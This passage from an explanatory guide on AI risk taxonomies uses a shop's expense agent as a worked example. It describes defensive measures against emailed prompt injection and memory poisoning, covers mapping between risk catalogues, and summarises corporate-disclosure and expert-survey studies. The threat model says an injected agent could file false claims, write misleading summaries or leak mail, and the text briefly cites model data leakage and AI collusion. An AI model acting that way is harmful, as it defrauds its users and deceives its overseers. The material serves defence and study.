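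The shop should first make the agent run with the permissions of whoever is asking. When Priya wants to file her expenses, the agent gets a token that works only for her mailbox and her claims, and expires when the job ends. This limits the damage from an attack to one mailbox instead of 300. An attacker could still gain control of the agent and do anything that Priya's permissions and the agent's tools allow. If Priya is the finance director, her mailbox may be worth more to the attacker than all the others.

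The agent also needs only two tools, one to search for receipts and one to create a draft claim. Without tools to send email, open web links or change bank details, it can't carry out most of the attacker's instructions, even if it tries to. A false claim is still possible, but the attacker would gain little because the money would go to Priya's own account. The attacker would also struggle to get information out through the agent, because it can't send anything outside the company. A thief with a stolen token could still copy emails directly from the mail server until the token expired.

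An attacker can gain lasting control through the agent's memory. The agent might save Priya's usual cost codes, and an attacker could use an email to try to add a note that claims from a certain hotel need no receipt. The shop can protect the memory by letting the agent save only a few fixed fields, never free text, and by asking Priya to confirm each change. These measures don't stop an instruction that takes effect immediately, and Priya may confirm a change without reading it.

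Human approval limits how control of the agent can be used, at least for payments. Priya should see each draft claim beside the original receipt, and her manager should approve anything above £100. The finance system has to generate that screen itself, because an agent following an attacker's instructions could write a reassuring summary of a false claim. The manager's approval also helps when Priya is cheating. But approval works less well when reviewers get bored, and 300 employees with four claims a month would produce 1,200 to check. Approval also doesn't stop someone from reading Priya's email, which doesn't require a claim.

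A log of the agent's actions can help the shop stop an attack sooner and see afterwards what the attacker reached, though it prevents neither the takeover nor the misuse. The log should record who made each request, which emails the agent opened, which tools it called and what it filed, and the agent must not be able to edit the log. Somebody also has to check it, and the shop could set an alert for any request that opens more than 50 emails. If a thief uses a token without the agent, the activity will appear only in the mail server's log, so the shop needs to watch both logs.

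Revocation takes away the attacker's control. The shop should be able to cancel every token, switch the agent off and hold unpaid claims within minutes. It should also clear the agent's memory, because a note planted there would survive a change of tokens. These steps do not recover emails that someone has already copied.

After all six measures, the most serious remaining risk is exposure of the mailboxes' contents. The shop could remove most of that risk by having employees forward their receipts to a separate mailbox. The agent would then never need to open anyone's inbox, and a stolen token would expose mostly hotel bills and train tickets. Forwarding takes a few seconds per receipt, which seems worth it. The shop would have saved itself some work if it had considered this change when it first described the use.

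### Assigning the measures and watching them

If the shop keeps the original plan, each measure needs an owner and a check to become a control.

| Control | Owner | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's permissions and short-lived tokens | Head of IT | Each month, try to open a colleague's email through the agent |
| Two tools only | The agent's developer | Compare its tools with the approved list before each release |
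| Fixed memory fields | The agent's developer | Send test emails that try to plant a note |
| Approval beside the receipt | Finance manager | Insert ten false claims each quarter and count the approvals |
| Action log | Security officer | Trace five payments a month back to the original emails |
| Revocation | Security officer | Time a drill twice a year |

Naming an owner doesn't guarantee that she does the work. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) criticises the Unified Control Framework on this point because a control can match the right regulation while nobody enforces it. Eisenberg and colleagues accept that companies also need independent assessment. The checks in the table help because most of them test whether the control works, rather than relying on the owner to confirm that it exists.

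When parts of an agent come from different suppliers, it can be difficult to decide who is responsible for an action, according to IBM's *KI-Agenten* (2025), the German edition of its paper on agents. The shop should agree in advance with its mail and model suppliers on who can cancel which tokens, because it may not have time to find out during an attack.

The shop also has to notice when its description of the use is no longer accurate. Employees might start asking the agent to draft letters, which is the kind of drift GAF-Guard is meant to detect, or a developer might add a tool for booking travel. An attacker could use that tool to spend the shop's money without filing a claim, bypassing the approval step. The shop should select risks again before it releases the tool, and keep the old assessment so that people can see which version of the agent each decision applied to.

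## Mapping one taxonomy to another

A company that has sorted its risks by one taxonomy often finds the measures it wants filed under another. Suppose the clothes shop has recorded all its assessments under the IBM atlas's entries, so the record for its refund chatbot includes "toxic output". It wants to use the actions in NIST's generative AI profile, but NIST groups those under 12 different risks, none of which is called "toxic output". Bagehorn and colleagues see this as a common difficulty for people who want to adopt a new taxonomy after categorising everything by an old one.

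A mapping saves the shop from sorting its records again for each new list it wants to use. For NIST's list, it records which categories correspond to toxic output, so the shop can go straight to the actions listed under them. Whether those actions suit the chatbot depends on how well the categories correspond, so IBM's software, AI Atlas Nexus, gives each mapping one of five types.

### Five kinds of match

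The five types come from SKOS, a web standard for organising and linking vocabularies. The meanings below follow IBM's definitions, and the examples come from the output of IBM's tutorial for the software, run in November 2025.

| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | People can use the two categories interchangeably in a wide range of searches | IBM's "impact on the environment" and NIST's "environmental impacts" |
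| Close match | People can use them interchangeably in some searches | IBM's "toxic output" and NIST's "dangerous, violent, or hateful content" |
| Broad match | The linked category is wider | From IBM's "evasion attack" to NIST's "information security" |
| Narrow match | The linked category is narrower | The same link in reverse, from "information security" to "evasion attack" |
| Related match | The two have some association | IBM's "toxic output" and "violent crimes" in AILuminate, a safety benchmark |

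The definitions of exact and close matches are about information retrieval. Someone who searches for toxic output will probably find documents on hateful content useful too. But two categories can meet these definitions even if the mitigations for one don't work for the other, because reusing mitigations requires a stronger match than search does.

A mapping labelled "exact" can overstate how similar two entries are. IBM records its hallucination entry as an exact match for NIST's "confabulation", which covers any false content that a model states confidently. IBM's definition is narrower and may exclude a wrong answer quoted accurately from an outdated returns policy. "Close match" would be a safer label, although most of the 18 actions NIST lists for confabulation would probably still help with hallucination as IBM defines it.

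### Standards, vocabularies and the graph

The Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM) is a common format for recording mappings. Besides the two categories and their relation, a record can include its author, the author's confidence and the reason for the match. Mapping Commons' *Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM)* gives expert review and identical names as example reasons. People usually store the records in a table with one mapping per row. A sample row in IBM's *Preparing taxonomy mappings* links "violent crimes" to IBM's "harmful output" as a related match, gives the date and the author's email address, and marks the match as made by hand.

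SSSOM doesn't define "risk" or "control". IBM took those definitions largely from the AI Risk Ontology (AIRO), in which Golpayegani and colleagues link AI systems to their risks and controls. A companion vocabulary, VAIR, adds 402 terms that are more specific, including 44 for sources of risk and 20 for controls.

The Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV) began as a way to describe how organisations process personal data under the EU's privacy law, the GDPR. The community group that maintains it later agreed to cover AI and adopted concepts from AIRO and VAIR. The shop could then use one set of terms to describe both the customer addresses its refund agent stores and the risk of someone stealing them.

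IBM converts the SSSOM tables and loads them into its knowledge graph along with the taxonomies. A knowledge graph is a network of records with labelled links that software can follow. In November 2025 the graph had 556 risk records from 11 taxonomies, but some of these aren't risks. One is MIT's code for "AI" as the cause of a risk, which is linked to 17 IBM entries.

In IBM's format, a risk record lists the categories it matches but has no fields for who made each match, why, or how confident they were. Anyone who doubts a match has to look for those details in the mapping tables.

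### From toxic output to 33 actions

IBM defines toxic output as hateful, abusive, profane or obscene content, including bullying. The tutorial's November version lists no recommended actions and no detector for this risk. An earlier version, IBM's *Risk Atlas Nexus Quickstart*, addresses the same gap with the comment "Let's try the related risks?"

The record has matches with 13 entries in other taxonomies. Only two are close matches, and both are NIST categories with actions attached.

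| NIST category | Actions |
|---|---|
| Dangerous, violent, or hateful content | 30 |
| Obscene, degrading, and/or abusive content | 14 |
| In both lists | 11 |
| Distinct actions (30 + 14 − 11) | 33 |

A program that simply joined the two lists would report 44 actions, 11 of them twice. The other 11 matches are only "related", and following them too would add three measures from Credo AI's Unified Control Framework and three Google detectors, for sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment.

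These counts may have changed, because PyPI, the public index of Python software, lists a newer release from 23 April 2026. IBM has also renamed the fields that hold the mappings, so a script written for the 2025 version may need changes before it finds any matches. A company would need to run the lookup again on the version it installs to get current counts.

Only some of the 33 actions suit the refund chatbot. NIST suggests filtering harmful content and comparing a system's output with the organisation's own guidelines, and both would help with a chatbot that swears at customers. Another action, assessing safety to physical environments, has little to do with swearing. NIST's category of obscene content is also mainly about images, including sexual images of children and intimate images of adults who did not consent, and a text-only chatbot can't produce images. After the lookup, someone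 still has to read the 33 actions and decide which to adopt.

### When a match misleads

Measures for a broad category often don't help with a narrower one. In an evasion attack, someone makes small changes to an input so that the model gets it wrong, for example by altering a few pixels in a photo. IBM maps this risk to information security as a broad match. Strong passwords improve information security, but they don't stop an attacker from uploading an altered photo through an ordinary account. Measures for the narrower category can also leave parts of the broader one unaddressed. Training the model on altered photos may help against evasion, but it doesn't protect against a stolen password.

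Close matches become unreliable when a program follows several in a row. IBM's toxic output risk is a close match for NIST's dangerous content, which is a close match for a Credo AI risk about inciting violence or explaining how to commit crimes. But IBM links toxic output directly to the Credo AI risk only as a related match, which seems right, since insulting someone is very different from explaining how to commit a crime. Under SKOS, software can't assume that close matches carry over in this way, and the definition gives the danger of "compound errors" as the reason. If 80% of mitigations remained suitable after each step, only 64% would be suitable after two steps and 51% after three.

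Following two "related" matches in a row can link risks that have little in common. Toxic output is related to MIT's code for risks that an AI system causes, and that code is related to IBM's copyright infringement risk. A program that followed both links would suggest copyright measures for a chatbot that produces toxic output.

Biologists have had similar trouble. The European Bioinformatics Institute built a tool called OxO to map between datasets labelled with different ontologies. *OxO2* (2025) reports that the first version's mappings were not necessarily logically sound and lacked information such as who had written and reviewed them. Harmse, Iqbal and colleagues built the second version to fix these problems.

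IBM's software makes this mistake easy. The tutorial's function for finding related risks returns all 13 matches for toxic output in one list, without marking which are close. A program that collects every action from that list treats "violent crimes" the same as the two NIST categories.

A mapping can also have the wrong type. The tutorial's output lists IBM's "human exploitation" as a narrow match for NIST's obscene, degrading and abusive content, which would make it one kind of such content. But IBM's entry is about the poor pay and working conditions of people who label training data. The two are connected because some of these workers have to look at abusive material all day, and one of NIST's 14 actions is for organisations to assess the effects on people exposed to such material during training. However, a company can also underpay someone for labelling photos of shoes, so "related"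 would be a better description. It would also help a manager who looked up human exploitation see that most of the 14 actions won't improve working conditions.

Another of the tutorial's narrow matches seems to be the wrong way round. The tutorial lists IBM's "dangerous use" as narrower than NIST's category for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but IBM's entry covers using a model solely to harm people by any means, including hacking. A company that relied on the match could adopt NIST's measures for that category and wrongly conclude that it had dealt with all dangerous use.

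### Mappings for unauthorized use

As of May 2025, IBM's online entry for unauthorized use lists no related risks and no mitigations. The knowledge graph also lacks at least one mapping that the entry should have. In the November tutorial, MIT's code for risks that occur after deployment links to 41 IBM entries, including jailbreaking and prompt injection, but not to unauthorized use or IBM's other entries on attacks against agents. Unauthorized use should be included because someone can take over the shop's refund agent only after the shop has deployed it. IBM may have made these links before it added the agentic entries.

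The graph may still link unauthorized use to something else, and a company can check by looking up the record. An empty result doesn't rule out a link, because a link stored in one record doesn't always appear when searching from the other. In the tutorial, IBM searches for add-ons linked to hallucination and expects one, but the search returns none. Yet the record for an add-on that checks whether a question can be answered from the supplied documents lists hallucination as a related risk. The shop should therefore also search the records of the mitigations it is considering.

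If the shop finds nothing, it can write its own mappings, since Vejsbjerg and colleagues designed the system to let organisations add their own content. The suggestions below are illustrations and don't come from IBM.

| Category to link to | Suggested relation | What the shop would find there |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's information security | Broad match | General security actions |
| MIT's subdomain on vulnerabilities and attacks | Broad match | Similar risks, but no linked measures |
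| OWASP's excessive agency | Related match | Reasons to remove functions, narrow permissions and require approval |

Excessive agency and unauthorized use have the weakest relation in this table, because excessive agency doesn't require an attacker. Relating them still leads to some of the most useful measures, since limiting what an agent can do reduces the damage from both.

Ignoring related matches altogether would therefore be a mistake. The five match types describe how similar two categories are in meaning, but a measure carries over when the two risks share a cause or a condition. A sensible rule is to let software copy measures across exact matches, subject to a quick check, and have a person review any measures it finds through the other four types.

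### Who makes the mappings and who checks them

People can write mappings by hand or have software suggest them. IBM's guide describes two automatic methods, which it calls experimental. In the first, the software converts each risk's description into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and proposes the closest matches. In the second, the software prompts a language model to judge whether two risks might be related. IBM calls human verification "essential" before anyone adds the results to the graph.

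The guide gives no accuracy figures for either method. Its sample settings, a little surprisingly, use a language model intended for programming and allow some randomness in its answers, so asking about the same two risks twice could produce different suggestions. The sample script combines the suggestions from both methods without removing duplicates.

Some links in the November graph are worth rechecking. AILuminate's "violent crimes" has a related match with "groundedness", the Granite Guardian category for replies that a supplied document doesn't support. Google's "harassment" has a related match with over- or under-reliance on AI. Several matches also appear twice in the same record. *AI Atlas Nexus*, IBM's description of the 2026 software, says only that mappings "are proposed" between taxonomies, and between risks and actions.

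Automation is appealing because the number of possible pairs grows quickly with the size of the taxonomies. Comparing the atlas's 95 entries with NIST's 12 risks involves 1,140 pairs, which would take one person 19 hours at a minute each. Comparing the atlas with the 314 categories in AIR 2024 involves 29,830 pairs, or about 500 hours. That may be why IBM's sample script leaves out AIR 2024. The first few AIR 2024 records in the tutorial have no mappings.

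As with rare categories of incident, a high rate of correct answers can hide poor results, because most pairs don't match. Suppose 60 of the 1,140 pairs between the atlas and NIST are real matches. If a model finds 54 of them and wrongly proposes 54 of the other 1,080 pairs (5%), it has judged about 95% of all pairs correctly, but half of its proposals are wrong. Publishing the share of proposals that are right and the share of real matches found would be more informative.

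A mapping's presence on an official website doesn't guarantee its quality either. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists mappings that users of NIST's wider AI framework have submitted, each linking the framework to another resource. To be listed, a mapping must reflect the framework accurately and cover a resource that anyone can use for free. NIST adds that listing a mapping does not imply that NIST endorses the other resource, or that either the framework or the resource covers everything in the other.

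One of these documents compares the framework with ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard on managing AI risk. It lists NIST's "govern" function beside ISO clauses on leadership, responsibilities and resources, but doesn't label the individual links as exact, broad or related. A compliance officer can use it to find the relevant passages, but shouldn't assume that a company that follows the listed clauses has done everything NIST asks for under "govern".

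### One common taxonomy or many mapped ones

A single taxonomy that everyone used would remove most of these problems. Researchers could attach each measure, test and incident to a category once, and every company could find it there without the errors that come from translating between taxonomies. By contrast, mapping the 11 taxonomies in IBM's graph directly to one another means comparing 55 pairs, and a new edition of any one taxonomy means checking ten of those comparisons again.

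Golpayegani and colleagues considered an exhaustive, commonly agreed taxonomy but decided it was impractical for their project, because so many taxonomies already existed and the people using them would have had to reach a consensus. A deeper difficulty is that taxonomies serve different purposes. The EU Code's four risks determine what a company must assess, while Eticas's categories determine what an auditor tests. A merged list would probably be too long for the company's assessment or too vague for the auditor's tests.

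A compromise is to choose one taxonomy as a hub and map all the others to it, which takes only ten comparisons for 11 taxonomies. But a company would have to go through the hub to get from one of the other taxonomies to another, and two close matches in a row don't reliably make a close match overall. The hub would also have to be detailed. NIST's 12 risks would be easy to map to, but with so few categories, evasion attacks and stolen passwords would both end up under information security.

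It seems better for taxonomies to share a structure and let their lists of risks differ. Golpayegani and colleagues first put everything in a single ontology, then separated the basic concepts from the specific ones because it had become harder to manage and reuse. As the EU's AI Act went through successive versions, the basic concepts stayed largely the same, but new specific ones kept appearing. People can probably agree on what a risk source or a control is long before they agree on a full list of risks.

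Even a shared structure is slow to spread. Golpayegani and colleagues analysed 63 works that had cited AIRO by July 2026 and found that 22, including IBM's software, had reused it. Most of the others only mentioned it as related work or background. They found only two studies that reused AIRO through the Data Privacy Vocabulary, although that vocabulary already has many users.

A single company, such as the clothes shop, doesn't have to wait for any of this. It can keep its records under the IBM atlas and map only the entries that apply to its systems to the one or two catalogues it takes measures from. If 15 entries apply to its expense agent, comparing them with NIST's 12 risks means checking 180 pairs, or about three hours' work. It should also record the edition of each list, because "OWASP 6" meant excessive agency in the 2025 edition but means unbounded consumption in the 2026 edition.

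## Whether a list of risks leads to better mitigation

People who publish risk taxonomies generally hope that organisations using them to sort their work will notice more risks and mitigate them better. At the clothes shop, someone would first have to notice that strangers can email instructions to the expense agent. The shop would then have to act, perhaps by taking away some of the agent's tools, and the change would have to reduce the shop's losses. A list could help someone notice the risk without making the shop more likely to act or the change more likely to work.

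### Evidence on noticing

The best evidence is about whether lists help people notice risks, not whether they lead to better mitigation, and most of it tests software built around a list. *Farsight* (2024) describes a tool that suggests possible uses, affected people and harms to someone designing an AI application. People who used it anticipated significantly more harms than people who used an existing guide, and the harms were of similar quality. But a language model wrote the suggestions, so the benefit may have come from the suggestions rather than from the categories.

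Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) also examined mitigations in *Privy*. They gave 24 AI practitioners who weren't privacy experts a privacy assessment they had built around a taxonomy of AI privacy risks. Some used a plain document template and others a version with suggestions from a language model. Thirteen privacy experts judged that both groups had identified relevant risks and proposed appropriate measures, and rated the language-model group higher. Everyone had the taxonomy, so the study can't show how the practitioners would have done without one. The plans were also for product concepts, and nobody had to carry them out.

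*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) compares three taxonomies, including MIT's, by asking people to sort five risk scenarios into each and rate how easy it was. This is a sensible test of whether the categories are usable, but it doesn't test whether they help people notice risks, because the participants were given the risks.

Evidence from software development is more direct and less encouraging. In an online experiment with 150 participants, asking code reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to find a vulnerability. Giving them a security checklist as well made no significant further difference, even when the researchers had tailored it to the flaws in the code. Research on software projects has also found that checklists help managers identify more risks, but that the number they identify doesn't correlate significantly with their decisions. A list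 may matter more to the shop, which has to think about 95 entries, than to a code reviewer looking for one kind of problem in a short text. Still, any study of taxonomies should check whether a plain request to think about risks would work as well.

### What 200 large companies acknowledge

Outsiders can rarely see how a company manages its AI risks, so researchers rely largely on what companies publish. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, studied the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value in December 2025 and another 100 chosen at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. They collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, mostly in January and February 2026. In June they emailed 178 of the companies to ask for corrections, and 16 replied.

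The researchers searched the documents for 165 terms about AI, its risks and measures against them. They used GPT-5.2, a language model, to classify whether each matching passage acknowledged any of MIT's 24 risks, and a person then reviewed the result for every company and risk. A passage acknowledged a risk if it recognised the risk as existing or relevant, whether or not the company described a response. On a sample of 500 passages, agreement about whether a passage acknowledged any risk was somewhat higher between the model and human coders (kappa of 0.64 to 0.88) than among the human coders (0.43 to 0.72).

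Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged none of the 24 risks, and the average company acknowledged 2.9. The researchers estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none (95% confidence interval 54% to 70%).

| Share of the 100 largest companies | Risks they acknowledged |
|---|---|
| 25% to 41% | Discrimination (41%), weapons and cyberattacks (35%), fraud and scams (29%), loss of privacy (26%), devaluation of human creativity (25%) |
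| 15% to 19% | Lack of transparency (19%), lack of capability or robustness (18%), false information (16%), environmental harm (16%), AI security vulnerabilities (15%) |
| 6% to 12% | Disinformation and influence (12%), toxic content (9%), governance failure (7%), overreliance (6%) |
| 1% to 4% | Unequal performance (4%), loss of human agency (4%), dangerous capabilities (4%), inequality and unemployment (3%), misalignment (2%), multi-agent risks (1%) |
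| None | Competitive dynamics, loss of consensus reality, concentration of power, AI welfare |

Unauthorized use, as IBM defines it, would fall mostly under AI security vulnerabilities. Fifteen of the 100 largest companies acknowledged that risk, but only an estimated 2.4% of the largest 1,000 did.

The data on mitigation are much more limited. Seventy-one of the 100 largest companies reported at least one measure, compared with 68 that acknowledged at least one risk, so at least three described measures without naming any of the 24 risks. The researchers had meant to link each measure to the risk it addressed, but companies rarely gave enough detail, so there is no figure for how many companies that acknowledge the risk of discrimination also report addressing it. Saeri and colleagues had found the same problem in their earlier survey of published guidance, and warned that the missing links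 between measures and risks make measures harder to select, carry out and evaluate.

If a company doesn't mention a risk in these documents, that is weak evidence that it neglects the risk. It may manage the risk well without saying so, and annual reports are written for investors, who care most about what could cost the company money. The study also left out model cards, which describe individual models and are where a developer might well discuss dangerous capabilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek are missing because their shares weren't publicly traded. So the finding that only two of 13 developers of general-purpose models acknowledged misalignment, while 11 acknowledged discrimination, may reflect the choice of documents as much as the developers themselves.

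The researchers also didn't record which companies organise their own work by a taxonomy. They used MIT's list to measure what companies say, so the study gives a baseline for the claim that taxonomies improve mitigation but doesn't test it.

### What experts think companies should worry about

To judge whether companies acknowledge the right risks, the researchers used a companion survey on the same 24 risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw each other's anonymous answers and reasons and could revise their own. This procedure, the Delphi method, is meant to reduce disagreements that come from misunderstanding the question.

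For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm for the period to 2030, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses). They did this both for a scenario in which organisations add no further AI-specific mitigations and for one in which they add "pragmatic", cost-effective ones.

| Risks with the highest average severity | Chance of catastrophe, no further mitigation | Chance with pragmatic mitigation |
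|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

The experts estimated that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without further mitigation. They estimated that pragmatic mitigation would leave five risks at 10% or higher, including environmental harm and inequality, and none below 5%.

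The risks that companies acknowledged were not closely related to these judgements. The correlation between a risk's severity and the share of companies that acknowledged it was −0.16, with a confidence interval from −0.54 to 0.28, so there could be a moderate relationship in either direction. Companies paid some attention to the risks of their own industry, as each extra point of vulnerability on the experts' five-point scale was associated with a rise of 7.4 percentage points in the share of companies that acknowledged the risk. But even where the experts rated a sector extremely vulnerable, companies did not acknowledge the risk 77% of the time. The experts assigned most of the responsibility for addressing the risks to general-purpose developers and governments, and companies were no more likely to acknowledge the risks that they were responsible for addressing.

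The probabilities deserve caution because many of the experts chose to take part, they rated only their own areas, and they have no record as forecasters. Specialists also tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than good generalist forecasters do. The order of the five risks in the table means little, because their average severities range only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5. A more telling result is that the experts put concentration of power near the top, while none of the 100 largest companies mentioned it, although a retailer could fairly say it can do little about that risk.

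The drop in the last column reflects the experts' belief that some sensible measures would help, and isn't evidence that mitigation works. The survey didn't define "pragmatic", so each expert imagined a different set of measures, and it included no question about which measures would be effective.

### Reported measures and effective ones

A company can truthfully report a measure that does very little. The clothes shop's statement that "a person approves every payment our expense agent proposes" would be true even if the finance manager clicked through 1,200 claims a month without reading them. A reported measure may also cover only one system out of twenty, or address a different risk from the one that matters. To call the approval step effective, someone would have to compare losses or errors with and without it, or at least insert false claims and count how many the manager catches.

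Published responses to incidents have the same limitation because, as the study of 9,705 database entries showed, news reports seldom follow up on whether a response worked. Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) makes a similar point about the safety policies of the leading AI developers. These policies tie a named risk to an action more firmly than most corporate documents do, because the developer promises to apply certain safeguards or withhold a model if it reaches a set level of capability. But the policies' effectiveness in practice remains largely untested, and nobody knows whether developers would keep these promises under commercial pressure.

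### A list without likelihoods can't set priorities

Critics of taxonomies object that entries don't show a company how likely or how severe each harm is, so 95 entries look equally urgent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to describe what estimating likelihood and severity would require. A risk model sets out the steps from a hazard to a harm, then estimates the probability of each step and the size of the damage.

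A small version for the expense agent shows the method. Suppose 120 emails a year contain hidden instructions, the agent obeys 5% of them, the manager misses 20% of the resulting false claims, and each one costs £500. The expected loss is

120 × 0.05 × 0.20 × £500 = £600 a year.

The shop could compare this with the ten bad refunds a year it expects from its chatbot, which cost perhaps £1,000 in total, and fix the chatbot first. But nobody really knows how often the agent obeys. The loss would be £120 if it obeys 1% of the time but £2,400 if it obeys 20% of the time, which would make the agent the first thing to fix.

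Multiplying the steps also assumes that they are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. An AI system that helps an attacker write malicious software probably also helps them evade detection. A Bayesian network, one of the two methods they compare, can represent such connections, but the work grows quickly with the number of quantities. Five quantities have ten pairs that might be connected, and ten have 45.

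Checking a model against reality is harder still. The workshop dealt with catastrophes, mainly cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and the worst of these haven't happened. Jackson and colleagues see no consensus on how to validate a model of such events. Estimates of ordinary losses are easier to check, since the shop could compare its estimate with a year of its own records, but the paper doesn't cover algorithmic bias or job losses.

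The objection is correct but incomplete, because risk modelling needs lists too. One method in the paper first classifies attackers, targets and means of attack to choose which scenarios to model. The paper's cyber models take their steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and nothing equivalent exists yet for biological weapons or loss of control. A scenario that nobody listed gets no probability, which is one reason the workshop participants thought many current models give only a lower bound on total risk.

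Rough estimates can also be enough to set priorities. Two models can produce very different estimates of the annual damage and still identify the same measure, out of three, as the one that would prevent the most. A rough guess about each of the 15 entries that apply to the shop's agent would be enough to find the two or three that deserve most of the shop's attention, provided the shop writes down the guesses so that someone can correct them.

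### Naming a risk doesn't show how to measure it

Galdon Clavell and colleagues complain that almost all taxonomies "stop at the catalog". An auditor who reads "personal data leakage" still has to decide what to test, what to count and how bad a given count is. They say MIT's repository maps the risks but isn't a tool for working through them. They consider IBM's atlas one of the most practical, but think it emphasises automated detection at the expense of governance, where they have seen many real failures begin.

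Their remedy is to attach a test to each way a risk can surface. In the one example they work through, a model receives somebody's email address in its prompt and later reveals it. The test asks for the address with zero, one and three examples of a model giving such data away. The results come from a published benchmark, DecodingTrust, for a version of GPT-4 from March 2023.

| Examples in the prompt | Share of trials that revealed the address | Severity (0 to 5) |
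|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1 |
| One | 51% | 4 |
| Three | 84% | 5 |

The risk receives the grade of its worst result, an E, and is marked as systemic because more than one condition scored badly. An average would have been 45% and would have hidden the most useful finding, that the model stopped refusing under slight pressure. The scale also depends on where the leaked data comes from. A model that repeats personal data from its training set reaches the top severity at 30%, compared with 60% for data from the prompt, because people whose details are in a training set usually don't know they are exposed.

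This improves on a definition and could also help with mitigation. A developer who adds a filter can rerun the same three tests and see whether the 84% figure falls. The catalogue also lists leaks of one customer's data to another as another way the risk can surface, but has no test for them yet, so an auditor can see that nobody has checked for them.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues give only one worked example, on an old model, with thresholds they call a first pass. They have run the whole procedure only on selected risks in two of their ten categories, privacy and bias. Eticas publishes the thresholds for that example and keeps the rest for its paid work, so outsiders can't easily check whether an E for privacy is as serious as an E for bias. Some risks may never fit the format. The taxonomy leaves out copyright and patents because testing the system can't settle them, and an auditor finds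 out that an appeals process is missing by asking for it, not by testing the system.

A defender of plain lists can answer that a risk has to be defined before anyone can test for it. If two testers mean different things by "leakage", their results can't be compared. That seems right, and it suggests judging a taxonomy partly by how many of its entries people have turned into tests.

### Different lists leave out different harms

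A list written for business customers may barely cover catastrophe or loss of control, while one written for the most advanced models may omit everyday harms such as an unfair loan decision. The EU's four systemic risks are an example of the second kind. Zhang notes that nearly all the leading developers' safety policies set triggers for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

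The split between AI ethics and AI safety originates in research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,775 papers from the two main conferences on AI ethics with 1,780 papers on AI safety in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They sorted the risks into 60 detailed categories for ethics and 56 for safety.

| Mostly in ethics papers | In both | Mostly in safety papers |
|---|---|---|
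| No way to appeal an automated decision | Systems that nobody can explain | Outside tampering with an agent's reward signal |
| Software that manages workers | Poor benchmarks | Collusion between AI systems |
| Data collected without consent | Weak governance | Systems that improve themselves |
| Unequal effects of climate damage | Malicious use | Stated reasoning that doesn't match the real process |

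The same risk category can cover different concerns. Safety and ethics researchers both study what happens when a system is given data unlike its training data, but safety researchers mostly measure the loss of performance, while ethics researchers ask whether the system becomes less fair. A company that took only the safety approach might see overall accuracy fall from 95% to 93% and miss that it had fallen to 70% for one small group of customers.

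Ethics and safety papers rarely discuss each other's field. About 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classify 95.4% of all the papers as not engaging with it in any depth. A language model assigned those classifications, and one author sorted the papers into risk categories from their titles and abstracts, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Because the comparison covers research papers rather than published lists of risks, it makes gaps in those lists likely but doesn't show which lists have them.

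A broad list can cover harms that a narrow one omits. MIT's 24 subdomains, for example, include both discrimination and misalignment. But some of the risks on a broad list will be irrelevant to some companies. A clothes shop gains nothing from assessing whether its refund chatbot could help build a weapon. A narrow list is fine for a company whose systems can't cause the omitted harms, as long as somebody checked that before choosing it. Developers of general-purpose models have the least excuse for using a single narrow list, because their models can cause harm through both discrimination and misalignment.

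### Do lists encourage box-ticking?

A manager under pressure may assume that the work is done once a checklist is complete. Corporate reporting on AI gives some grounds for this concern. In the company study, Saeri and colleagues discuss the Hiroshima AI Process framework, a voluntary international reporting scheme. Reviewers found the first 24 organisations' answers general and hard to verify. The second version, from May 2026, has more structured questions, but a company could still complete it without naming any risk it faces or saying which measure addresses which risk.

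Saeri and colleagues want companies to report a small common core of risks, plus others that depend on their industry and their role in developing or using AI, and to link each measure to a risk. In one encouraging precedent, UK-listed companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8% relative to European competitors after the United Kingdom required them to publish the figures. That is evidence that mandatory reporting can reduce harm, but emissions are a number that outsiders can track from year to year. A statement such as "We recognise the risk of bias" gives them nothing comparable to track, so a company could repeat it every year without changing anything.

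The remedy for box-ticking is probably to have forms ask for test results rather than whether a safeguard exists. An entry such as "false claims caught last quarter: seven of ten" requires somebody to have done the test, whereas "human approval: yes" can be entered without one. A taxonomy permits either kind of entry, so whether it leads to box-ticking depends a good deal on the form that a company builds around it.

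### What would settle the question

A convincing study would give comparable teams the same planned systems and randomly assign the teams to three groups. The first would use a taxonomy, the second would be asked to think hard about risks and given enough time to do so, and the third would work as usual. Without the second group, researchers couldn't tell whether any improvement came from the taxonomy's categories or just from paying more attention to risks, as the code review experiment showed.

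Before the teams began, outside experts would list each system's risks, later adding any valid ones that only the teams had found. Judges who didn't know which group a plan came from would then count its missed and superfluous risks and rate its mitigation measures, much as the privacy experts did for Privy. *RiskRAG* (2025) compares how people choose a model after reading either an automatically generated risk report or the ordinary risk section of a model's documentation. A study of taxonomies could likewise record whether teams changed their systems, as well as what they wrote down.

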